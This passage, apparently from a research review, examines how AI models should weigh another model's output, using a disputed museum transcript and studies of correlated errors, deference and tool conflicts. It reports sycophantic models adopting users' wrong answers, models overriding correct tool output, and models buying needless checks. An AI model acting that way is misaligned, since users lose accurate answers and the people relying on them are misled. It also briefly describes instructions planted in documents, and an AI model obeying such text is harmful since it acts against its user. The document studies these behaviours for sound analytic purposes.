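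Combining models with different designs can also help. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) describes a system in which recognisers vote on each word. The two best models passed seven and six of nine quality tests separately, and eight when combined. The combination failed only the test for hallucinated text, because on a handful of 500 clips one model wrote words where the other correctly wrote nothing.

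Agreement between two recognisers on a child's whole sentence is informative partly because there are many ways to get a sentence wrong, and two recognisers rarely make the same mistake. Agreement is less informative for a word with a near-homophone, because there is usually one likely wrong answer. If two recognisers both miss "species", both may well write "spices". Bondarenko and colleagues, whose lecture system compares two recognisers, list homophones and similar-sounding phrases among its remaining weaknesses.

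### Language models that make the same mistakes

There is much more evidence about shared errors when the second opinion comes from a chatbot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models.

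*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger pattern on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

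Researchers summarise this loss as an effective number of independent models. For n models with an average error correlation of ρ:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) studied nine models from seven families that judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses.

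| Source | Models | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. Independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The odds that a unanimous answer was right were therefore about ten to one instead of ten thousand to one.

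Asking one model several times adds even less. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested whether models could infer what a teammate believed in the card game Hanabi. By that paper's measure, three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were equivalent to 1.64 independent observers, and three copies of the more accurate Opus 5.5 to 1.11. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates. On three of its four data sets, the errors in two answers had a correlation of about 0.9 when both came from the same model and about 0.6 when they came from different models.

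The evidence is mixed on whether choosing a model from another company reduces shared errors. Kim and colleagues found fewer shared errors between companies, but Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of 15 open models to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. The effect is small because the term p₁p₂ in their formula remains even if the correlation drops to zero.

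Gorbett and colleagues also show how to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models both accept both statements, they have certainly made a shared mistake. The check misses shared errors when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

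An assistant that accepts audio may make the same errors as software that works from a transcript. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared the audio model Ultravox with a transcription pipeline that used a matching language model. Both sorted news stories by topic, and when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of these shared errors, the transcript was correct, so the language model had misinterpreted it. Other pairs' errors were less similar.

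The tasks behind these correlations are too different for any of them to serve as an estimate of the correlation between two readings of "spices", but they make independence a poor default assumption, especially for two capable models.

### Why disputed phrases are wrong more often than the rest

The app's overall accuracy isn't enough to judge a disputed phrase, even for someone with no view about the talk's topic. If 5% of the phrases in a transcript are wrong, it doesn't follow that "spices" is 95% likely to be right, because people are discussing that phrase only because it is disputed.

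In another illustrative example, a transcript contains 1,000 phrases, of which 50 (5%) are wrong. People who attended the talk dispute 60% of the wrong phrases, or 30, and 2% of the right ones, or 19. Of the 49 disputed phrases, 30 (61%) are wrong. An objection has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.02 = 30, so it raises the odds that the phrase is wrong from 1:19 to 30:19. The 5% error rate already includes the transcript's evidence, so also applying the 3.5 from the earlier example would count that evidence twice.

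This calculation assumes that the person disputing a phrase objects because they know something about what the speaker said from a source other than the transcript. The result changes sharply if they object for any other reason.

| Person who disputes | Wrong phrases disputed | Right phrases disputed | Disputed phrases that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended and remembers the talk well | 60% | 2% | 61% |
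| Attended but remembers it vaguely | 60% | 10% | 24% |
| Objects to unwelcome phrases, right or wrong | 60% | 60% | 5% |

The 60% may be too high. Wrong words are easy to overlook when they sound right and make sense. Even Harrington and colleagues missed several errors in their first rounds of correction, despite their extensive phonetic training. If people disputed only 30% of the wrong phrases and still disputed 2% of the right ones, 44% of disputed phrases would be wrong.

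Selection can also favour the person who presents the transcript. Suppose the user tried three independent apps, each with the figures of 0.7 and 0.2, and pasted in a line only because at least one wrote "spices". The chance of finding such an app is 1 − 0.3³ = 97% if the speaker said "spices" and 1 − 0.8³ = 49% if the speaker said "species". The ratio drops from 3.5 to 2, and with prior odds of 1 to 4 the probability of "spices" is 33% instead of 47%. The weight of the pasted line therefore depends on how many apps the user tried and what the others wrote.

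### What survives when nobody knows the inputs

One could object that the figures of 0.7 and 0.2 are invented and that nobody in a real argument knows the true ones. Forensic scientists have a similar dispute. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) argues that a likelihood ratio is personal to whoever calculates it, so an expert can't simply give a juror one to use. It recommends exploring the range of ratios that reasonable assumptions allow.

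The Swedish case shows the danger of trusting a single figure. The recording contained 29 undisputed examples of "dom" and 16 of "Tim". A standard statistical model fitted to them gave a ratio of 2 × 10⁷⁷ in favour of "dom". Morrison and colleagues rejected this figure because it is hard to tell from 16 examples how unusual a "Tim" can sound. Methods that allowed for the small sample gave more acceptable values.

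Varying the inputs in the museum case gives these probabilities for "spices":

| Prior odds for "spices" | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 3.5 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 27% | 47% | 71% |
| 1 to 1 | 60% | 78% | 91% |
| 4 to 1 | 86% | 93% | 98% |

The transcript raises the probability in every cell but doesn't prove the point in any of them. It would be a mistake to dismiss it just because it came from another AI. Someone who started with odds of 4 to 1 already thought the point was 80% likely before seeing the transcript.

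P(R | A) alone sets an upper limit on the likelihood ratio. Because P(R | B) can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1 / P(R | A). If the app writes "spices" for "species" at least 20% of the time, the ratio is at most 5, and a transcript can't raise a 20% probability above 56%, however reliably the app recognises "spices". If a second app repeats the first one's mistakes at least 85% of the time, its agreement can multiply the odds by at most 1 / 0.85, or about 1.18, which is weak evidence whatever the other figures are.

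The same reasoning strongly favours the transcript when the rival wording sounds quite different. If the user's opponent claims that the speaker said "forty new paintings", the chance that the app would write "spices" for "paintings" might be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000. Dividing 0.7 by that chance gives a ratio between 70 and 1,400. Even from prior odds of 1 to 4, the probability that the speaker said "spices" rather than "paintings" is then between 95% and 99.7%. The user can reach a firm answer with inputs almost as vague as those in the near-homophone case.

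The inputs can also be measured roughly. *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements* (2024) discusses turning an expert's flat statement, such as a claim that two traces match, into a likelihood ratio using studies of how often experts get such judgements right. A recogniser's transcript is also a flat statement. Someone with an accent like the speaker's could record the sentence 20 times with each word, on the same phone at the same distance, and run the clips through the app. If the app wrote "spices" for 14 of the 20 "spices" clips and 4 of the 20 "species" clips, the estimated ratio would be 3.5, with an approximate 95% range of 1.4 to 8.8. With prior odds of 1 to 4, that range gives a probability of "spices" between 26% and 69%.

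## How assistants respond to another model's output

If the user pastes "the traders came home with forty new spices" into the chat, the assistant should multiply its odds by the likelihood ratio, which was 3.5 in the worked example. Few experiments measure this change in odds. Most record how often a model changes its answer when the prompt attributes a different answer to a friend, an expert, a tool or another model. These experiments still show which features of a claim influence assistants most, and whether those features have much to do with the claim being true.

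### Experts, friends and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) put 900 yes-or-no questions to Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. Some prompts also included an answer attributed to one, three, five or nine friends, human experts or other language models. This answer was right half the time, so on average it gave no information about which answer was correct.

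The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when a group of nine had given it. The last column is the range of the four models' error rates when the prompt mentioned no group.

| Questions | Nine experts were wrong | Nine language models were wrong | No group mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a short passage | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
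| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

A model that ignored the group would still match its wrong answer whenever it made the same mistake on its own, so the group's influence is better measured by how much it raised the model's error rate. On the reading questions, nine other language models raised it by only about five percentage points, and friends had roughly the same effect. Nine experts raised it by about 25 points.

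For Llama, the researchers also measured how far a wrong group answer moved the odds on the reading questions. The average shift in log-odds was 7.97 for nine experts, 3.70 for nine language models and 2.31 for nine friends, which means the odds were multiplied by about 2,900, 40 and 10. Nine independent experts would justify a factor of 2,900 if each were right only 71% of the time, because (0.71 / 0.29)⁹ is roughly 3,000. It is also sensible to give nine language models less weight than nine independent experts, since language models tend to share errors. Llama's response is still flawed, because it had the passage and could usually answer correctly without help.

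In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The four models tested changed their answer in only 4% to 13% of cases. When they did, they moved towards the person's answer 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of question, if the person was called an expert, but only 28% to 40% of the time if the person was called a friend. The word "expert" therefore seems to matter more than whether the source is human. The same pasted line may get a different response if a user calls it "the official transcript" rather than "what my app came up with".

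Bajaj and Tiganj's models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer ones.

### Stated trust and bets on a track record

A second study, *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026), at first seems to contradict this. The researchers tested eight models in mid-2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, and two sizes each of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. They first asked for trust ratings from 1 to 100 for a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane or recommending a gift. All eight models rated the experts higher, by 5 to 31 points on average. The gap grew when the prompt used the term "LLM agent" for the algorithm and shrank when it used "expert algorithm".

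They then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with what had happened, and told them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The models now favoured the algorithm, often when it was the worse choice.

Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4, again using a larger and a smaller version of each. The table gives the chance of betting on the better predictor, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical models.

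| Models | Expert was better | Algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The 2024 findings can both be true because the two tests give the model different information. For a trust rating, the model sees only a label, so it can draw only on what its training text associates with "cardiologist" and "algorithm". For a bet, it has to compare two records. Many of the 2024 models did this badly and relied on another association, perhaps that algorithms are good at predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment resembles the trust rating, because their prompts gave a label and an answer but no record.

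By 2026, the models mostly bet on whichever of the expert and the algorithm had the better record, and their remaining preference for the algorithm was of borderline statistical significance. The trust ratings had changed direction, with all six models rating the algorithm above the expert more often than chance would predict, though the average gap was close to zero. Findings about whether assistants trust people or software more can apparently go out of date within two years.

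### Reliability in the prompt and reliability in the world

Newer assistants do respond to a track record when the prompt states it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that one of the wrong options was right. To make the challenge fair, they chose the wrong option that was most plausible according to another model.

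The assistants adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt attributed it to an expert, a reference work or several agreeing sources than when it attributed it to the user. The user had more influence than a neutral third party. When the prompt stated how accurate the source had been on earlier questions, the assistants followed it more often if the stated accuracy was higher.

Models do worse when they have to judge a source's reliability for themselves. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news site had given a different number, and asked for their answers again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in how reliable independent raters had judged them to be. When two sites made the same claim, the chance that a model moved its answer further toward the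 claim for the more reliable site was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though neither had much.

The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer and larger models were better at resisting false numbers but no better at telling good sources from bad. One of the instructions that helped was to rate the source's reliability before answering. In a survey of 299 American users of language models, most said that assistants should give more weight to reliable sources and that they would trust and use an assistant less if it didn't.

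A pasted transcript is usually the second, harder kind of case. The user rarely says how often the transcription app confuses similar-sounding words, so the assistant would have to know that already.

### When a tool contradicts other evidence

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave small open models two conflicting pieces of evidence, usually a series of readings and a written summary, and had them predict whether a risk would be high or low. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew which piece was right.

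When the two sources covered different periods, the models were fairly good at following the more recent one. They did worse when both covered the same period but one was unreliable, either because half of its readings were missing or because it came with a note that the underlying data was corrupted. Whatever came last in the prompt also tended to have more influence.

The models made their largest errors when the prompt included an outside forecast, which was always wrong. The prompt presented it as the prediction of a forecasting tool that had analysed the same observations the model could read. Gemma 2 9B and several of the Qwen3 models scored very highly with the observations alone, but often scored close to zero when the forecast came after the observations. The forecast affected Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B less.

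Deferring to the forecast was defensible in itself, because nothing in the prompt indicated that the tool was unreliable. But in one example the summary described a risk that was high and still rising, while the forecast for the next minute was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast that fits the observations so poorly should count for less. A machine derives a transcript from a recording, just as it derived the forecast from the observations, and neither adds new information about what happened. But an assistant without the audio can't check how well the transcript fits the recording.

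Carletti and colleagues tested no models with more than 14 billion parameters and none of the assistants most people use. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without working through the evidence first.

Models that do reason first can make the opposite mistake. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined open models trained to solve mathematical problems by writing and running short programs. One problem asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. The model reasoned its way to 18 and kept that answer even after its program returned the correct one, 17.

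In 40% to 60% of wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the program's output, and in more than half of these conflicts the model kept its own conclusion. For every model and set of problems, at least 15% of errors were cases where the model rejected a correct output. These figures cover only wrong answers, which are bound to include many cases where the model kept a mistaken conclusion, so they don't mean that models reject tool output that often in general.

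Xu and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the probabilities the model assigned to the program while writing it. If the geometric mean of these probabilities is above a threshold, the software tells the model to accept the output. Otherwise, it tells the model to think again. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a leading commercial assistant. A user also couldn't apply it to a pasted transcript, because the assistant didn't write the transcript and has no such probabilities for it.

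The two studies' results are compatible if the order of events matters. Carletti and colleagues' models received the forecast before they had reached any conclusion, whereas the mathematical models had often reached one before they received the tool's output. In the tests of audio models described earlier, answering early also made most models less likely to change their answers, whether the change would have been right or wrong.

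### When a tool contradicts what the model has learned

A tool can also contradict something the model learned in training. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked seven models to answer each question once from memory and once using only tools. When a model's two answers differed, they had it choose between them. The table gives the results for the five largest models. The middle columns show which answer was right, as a share of all conflicts, and the last two show how often the model chose the wrong answer when the other was right.

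| Model | Questions with a conflict | Tool right | Memory right | Neither right | Kept wrong memory | Followed wrong tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 51% | 19% | 30% | 41.9% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3% | 41% | 22% | 38% | 41.3% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 59% | 19% | 22% | 40.2% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9% | 31% | 43% | 26% | 37.3% | 35.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4% | 7% | 44% | 48% | 24.5% | 0.1% |

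When GPT-4o's answer from memory conflicted with its answer from a tool and one of them was right, it chose the right one about 58% of the time. Always following the tool would have raised that to 73%. The same rule would have worked badly for QwQ, whose answers from memory were right six times as often as its answers from tools in these conflicts. The models probably caused some of the tool errors themselves, as a model would by entering the wrong sum into a calculator.

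The "Neither right" column is a useful warning for arguments over transcripts that two contradictory sources can both be wrong. In the museum case, the speaker might have said "spaces".

Telling the models to beware of misinformation reduced the share of questions with a conflict only slightly, from 14.1% to 13.8% for GPT-4o. Letting them look up more documents reduced it to 11.5%. The models were all current in early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with later ones.

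### A test of calibrated reliance

All of these experiments measure which source a model follows, but the right amount of reliance also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort checking takes. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) includes both factors in a test of 324 scenarios. In each scenario, a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on the partner's work, check it, help the partner or do the job another way. The prompt states every probability and cost, so the best decision at each point can be calculated exactly.

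One scenario has three jobs, the first and last of type X and the second of type Y. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at each type. It succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at and 30% of the time at a type it is weak at. Failure costs 4, 8 and 12 on the three jobs, while a backup that guarantees success costs 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's skill at X, which makes the partner equally likely to be good or weak at that type.

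Suppose the model relies on the partner for the first job and the partner succeeds. That result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the odds that the partner is good at X rise from 7:3 to 7:1, or 87.5%. The software change then has to be taken into account:

P(good at X) = 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725

P(success on the last job) = 0.9 × 0.725 + 0.3 × 0.275 = 0.735

Expected cost of relying on the partner = 12 × (1 − 0.735) = 3.18

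This is less than the backup's cost of 3.5, so the model should rely on the partner again. If the first job had failed, the chance of success on the last one would be 51% and the expected cost 5.88, so the model should pay for the backup. The result of the Y job should make no difference, because skill at Y is not evidence of skill at X.

A decision counts as correct if no other choice has a lower expected total cost over the remaining jobs. Chu and Huang tested seven models.

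| Model | Correct decisions | Scenarios with all three correct | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Chose to learn when it paid (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |
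| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was close to perfect, so current technology can handle this kind of problem. The differences between the other models are partly due to how they formatted their answers. When the scoring software couldn't read an answer, the scenario ended, so DeepSeek missed 82 later decisions and Qwen missed 98.

#### Learning from a partner's record

To test whether the models learn from what a partner has done, Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of histories. In 31 pairs, the difference between the two histories should change the next decision, and in the other five it should not. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek changed or kept their decision correctly in all 36 pairs. Qwen, the weakest model, did so in 32. So all seven models respond to a partner's record and mostly ignore its irrelevant parts.

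An assistant can respond to evidence in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In one pair, a partner working under a basic contract either passes or fails a quality check. The best choice is to keep the basic contract after a pass and switch to a more expensive one that rewards performance after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and an even more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure, buying too much protection in both cases. If a pair counts only when both decisions were the best available, Sonnet's score falls from 36 to 31 and GPT-6 Luna's from 33 to 29, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stays at 36.

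The models also checked too often. In 32 scenarios, a test of the partner's work cost more than it could save, but six of the seven models bought such tests, and Sonnet did so 29 times. In one of these scenarios, the test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later cost by 0.046. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 had no value because the model's best next step was the same whatever the result.

Haiku and Sonnet were poor at using ordinary work to learn how good a partner was. In 15 scenarios, the best first move had a slightly higher immediate cost but provided this information. For example, a model could reserve the routes that two advisers recommended, at an expected cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser, at 1.860. Relying on one adviser would show whether that adviser was any good, whereas reserving both routes would show only whether at least one had worked. The extra information lowered the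 expected total cost over all three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68. Haiku chose the lower immediate cost in all 15 scenarios and Sonnet in 14.

Seven of these scenarios had a counterpart in which the model could buy the same kind of information through an explicit audit, and Sonnet bought it all seven times. Its problem was therefore not a general failure to seek evidence. It seems to recognise a check when the prompt labels it as one, but not when the information would come as a by-product of another choice.

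#### Supplying the probabilities

Some errors might come from miscalculating the probability of each possible state of the partner rather than from poor decisions. To test this, Chu and Huang reran 24 scenarios and gave the models the exact probabilities. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six comparable errors but got three decisions wrong that it had previously got right. Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new errors.

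Qwen improved most, getting all three decisions right in 20 scenarios, up from 12, but much of this gain came from giving readable answers more often. Only two decisions improved among those where both of its answers were readable. So for most of the models, knowing how reliable a partner is doesn't guarantee a sensible decision about when to rely on it.

In this test, each model went through each scenario once, so its results could change on a second run, and three decisions are too few to show how a model treats a partner over weeks of work. The scenarios also state how often good and weak partners succeed, which real conversations almost never do, so the scores are better read as an upper limit on how well these models would judge a real partner.

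### Insistence or evidence

When an assistant gives way to a user, it may be responding to evidence or to pressure. To look for signs that assistants were trying to please users, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they told the models that the score depended only on being right. The user's wrong belief had about the same influence either way.

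This is good evidence that the assistants weren't adjusting their answers to the audience at that moment. It is weaker evidence about where the behaviour comes from, because training that rewards agreement could produce a habit that persists when the user isn't looking.

When the user endorsed one wrong answer and a source endorsed another, models that changed their answer sided more often with whichever party the prompt made seem more trustworthy, usually by a large margin.

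*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that take in images as well as text, reports a different order of influence from Shapira and colleagues. A bare statement of the wrong answer swayed the models' answers 57.91% of the time on average, compared with 45.11% for an appeal to authority and 39.78% for an appeal to what other people think. The models included Mistral Small 4 and Grok 4.2 Reasoning. Different wording and tasks may explain the conflict. A model can also take a flat statement in a prompt, the usual form of a pasted transcript, as a fact about the task, whereas "an expert says" marks it as someone's opinion.

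#### Why resistance isn't enough

An assistant that rarely defers may just be slow to change any answer. Shapira and colleagues measured how often each model adopted an answer from the user and from a source described as trustworthy. On half of the questions, the model had first answered incorrectly and the user or source then offered the right answer.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a trustworthy source's answer |
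|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Neither model distinguishes very sharply between a user's unsupported opinion and a credible source. The rates at which they accepted the two differ by 20 points for Sonnet 5 and only six for Opus 5, which also rejected most of the help from good sources. A test of flattery alone would not measure this difference and would rank Opus 5 far above Sonnet 5.

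Instructions not to give in to the user had a similar side effect. Although they mentioned only the user, they also made the models less likely to follow trustworthy sources. This drop was closely correlated with the drop in giving in to users (0.87 for the commercial models). In two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers found the 1,000 weights that contributed most to giving in to users and set them to zero. General abilities barely changed, but the models became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same.

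*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) studies four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It finds that a model that has learned to resist a user who says "I think the answer is B. Are you sure?" can end up also resisting a user who supplies a relevant note.

*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) separated evidence from pressure more strictly. Each of its 36 scenarios concerned one proposition, such as whether a patient should receive antibiotics, and had four versions, with or without a new relevant fact and with or without someone pushing for a conclusion. The fact and the pressure always supported the same conclusion, so comparing the versions shows how much each contributes.

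Guo and Cui ran all 36 scenarios on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and a dozen on Gemma 3 12B. Which model seemed more open to evidence or to pressure depended on details of the test, such as whether the model had to give a probability or a recommendation. Some models told to resist pressure moved away from the answer the user wanted. Such a model would score well on a simple test of flattery, even though the user was still influencing its answer.

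The small models in the last two studies are much weaker than current assistants. Only Shapira and colleagues tested leading commercial models from 2026 on this question, and they didn't compare repeated insistence with new evidence over a long argument, the form that many disputes about transcripts take.

### What this suggests about a pasted transcript

None of these studies tested how an assistant responds when a user pastes in an automatic transcript to prove it wrong. Shapira and colleagues came closest. In one version of their experiment, the assistant called a lookup tool that returned a wrong answer. In another, the user only reported that the tool had returned it. The report influenced most of the models nearly as much as the real result did, although a user could misread, misremember or invent it. Billa's text-only test, described earlier, also came close. Gemini and GPT-4o rarely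 followed a false transcript when they also had a better one from Whisper, but the prompt had told them which to trust.

Based on these results, a pasted line is often likely to influence an assistant strongly, because it looks like tool output, the user states it as fact, and it comes at the end of the conversation. These features are present whether or not the recogniser can tell "species" from "spices".

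The influence could be larger than the published figures, because most of the experiments used questions that the models could answer from their own knowledge. An assistant has no such knowledge of what a speaker said in a museum. If it never had the audio, deferring to the other model is also easier to justify, because the assistant's only evidence for "species" is an earlier transcript.

Predictions for a particular assistant are much less certain. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 come from the same company and generation, yet one adopted the user's answer about a fifth of the time and the other about four-fifths. A user who sees one assistant keep its answer and another apologise therefore learns very little about the recording, though they do learn something about the assistants.

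Putting the missing information into the prompt is the best-supported way to get a more proportionate response. Assistants were poor at supplying a source's reliability themselves but responded to it when the prompt stated it, and GPT-5.6 Sol used such figures almost perfectly. A user could say which app produced the line, whether anyone has listened to the recording, and how often the app wrote "spices" for "species" in a trial. Chu and Huang's results suggest that some assistants would still misuse those figures.

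## What an assistant should do with a disputed output

Most users will paste in the line without any figures, and the assistant still has to reply. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for how their assistants should treat text from sources other than the user.

### What the developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, uses the term "conversational inputs" for documents, search results, tool results and similar material. This includes pasted transcripts and the output of another copy of Claude that has done part of the same task. Claude is therefore not bound by instructions in a text just because the same model wrote it.

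Claude should judge these inputs by how reliable they are. In Anthropic's examples, Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality websites. If an input contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information, not commands.

A transcription app fits neither example well. It may be well established, but it can still over-correct "species" to "spices" without being faulty in the usual sense. An assistant that waited for clear evidence of a fault would accept nearly every error of this kind.

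OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025, version of 27 October), ranks the possible sources of instructions, from the company's own fixed rules down to the user. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs come last and have "no authority by default". If a user pastes something without quotation marks, the assistant should work out where the pasted part begins and ends and treat it as quoted. The line from the museum talk therefore counts as quoted text however the user enters it.

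One exception is an assistant that writes software, which can follow the instructions in a project's own files because the user would expect it to. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* call this "implicit authority". The notes also list an 18 August 2026 update to the Model Spec that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. One such premise is the claim that a pasted line is "the actual transcript" and proves the assistant wrong.

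These documents describe what the companies aim for, and their models sometimes fall short. When OpenAI measured compliance with the Model Spec on text-only prompts, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Anthropic says in its online introduction to *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals.

### Obeying a text and believing it

Whether an assistant should follow instructions in a pasted text is a separate question from how far it should believe the text. Both developers discuss these questions in terms of trust, which can blur the difference. OpenAI says that a random web page "should not be trusted at all", but the passage is about following instructions on the page, which could still be right about a museum's opening hours.

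Suppose the transcript of the talk contains the sentence "Delete the old catalogue". An assistant with access to the user's files shouldn't delete anything because of that line, even though it may be excellent evidence that the speaker said those words.

The user can tell the assistant to write "spices" in the summary, and the assistant should normally do it. But the instruction doesn't make it more likely that the speaker said "spices", so the assistant can change the word and still say that nobody has checked it.

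It makes sense for an assistant to have a strict default against following instructions it finds in web pages and documents, because attackers hide commands there and obeying one could do serious damage. The assistant doesn't need a similar default for deciding what to believe. Anthropic asks Claude to express no more and no less confidence than it has, so Claude should neither dismiss the transcript as untrusted text nor accept it because the user insists.

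### Three policies

The simplest policy is to defer to the specialist model. The recogniser had the audio, which the assistant may not have had, and recognisers get most words right. A fixed rule also means the assistant doesn't have to decide each case, which it may do badly. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-4o would have done better by always following the tool than it did by choosing case by case.

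A second policy is to keep the original answer until someone shows that it is wrong. The best argument for this policy is that it reduces the incentive to manipulate the answer. If pasting in a line from another model is enough to change an answer, a determined user can get almost any answer by trying apps until one gives the desired wording, or by inventing the line. Other people who rely on the assistant's summary would then be relying on an answer that the user got by persistence.

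The remaining policy is to treat the line as a report of unknown reliability and reason from how it was made. In effect, the assistant estimates the line's likelihood ratio and adjusts its odds to match, whereas the other two policies decide in advance to give the line nearly full weight or almost none. The main argument against this policy is that assistants have been poor at judging a source's reliability for themselves, so they may lack the skill it requires.

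#### The museum recording

Suppose the assistant never had the audio and summarised an earlier automatic transcript that read "species". It can't resolve the dispute by deferring to the system that had the audio, because both wordings come from systems that had it. Keeping the original answer doesn't resolve it either, since that just favours whichever transcript arrived first.

By considering how the two lines were produced, the assistant can at least see that the problem is two recognisers disagreeing about a pair of words that sound nearly the same. It can say which word it thinks is slightly more likely, and that checking the recording would probably settle the question.

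Deferring works well if the rival wordings sound different, as "spices" and "paintings" do. In such cases, reasoning about the recogniser's likely errors leads to the same answer, so the simpler rule is enough.

#### The assistant's own voice

Suppose a user asks a voice assistant what a museum ticket costs and records the spoken reply on a second phone. A transcription app turns the recording into "fifty pounds", but the assistant's text log has "fifteen pounds".

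If the product uses a separate model to read the log aloud, the log is the better record of the words the assistant composed, so deferring to the specialist would mean relying on a worse one. Keeping the original answer gets the wording right, but it would do that even if the voice had mispronounced the number.

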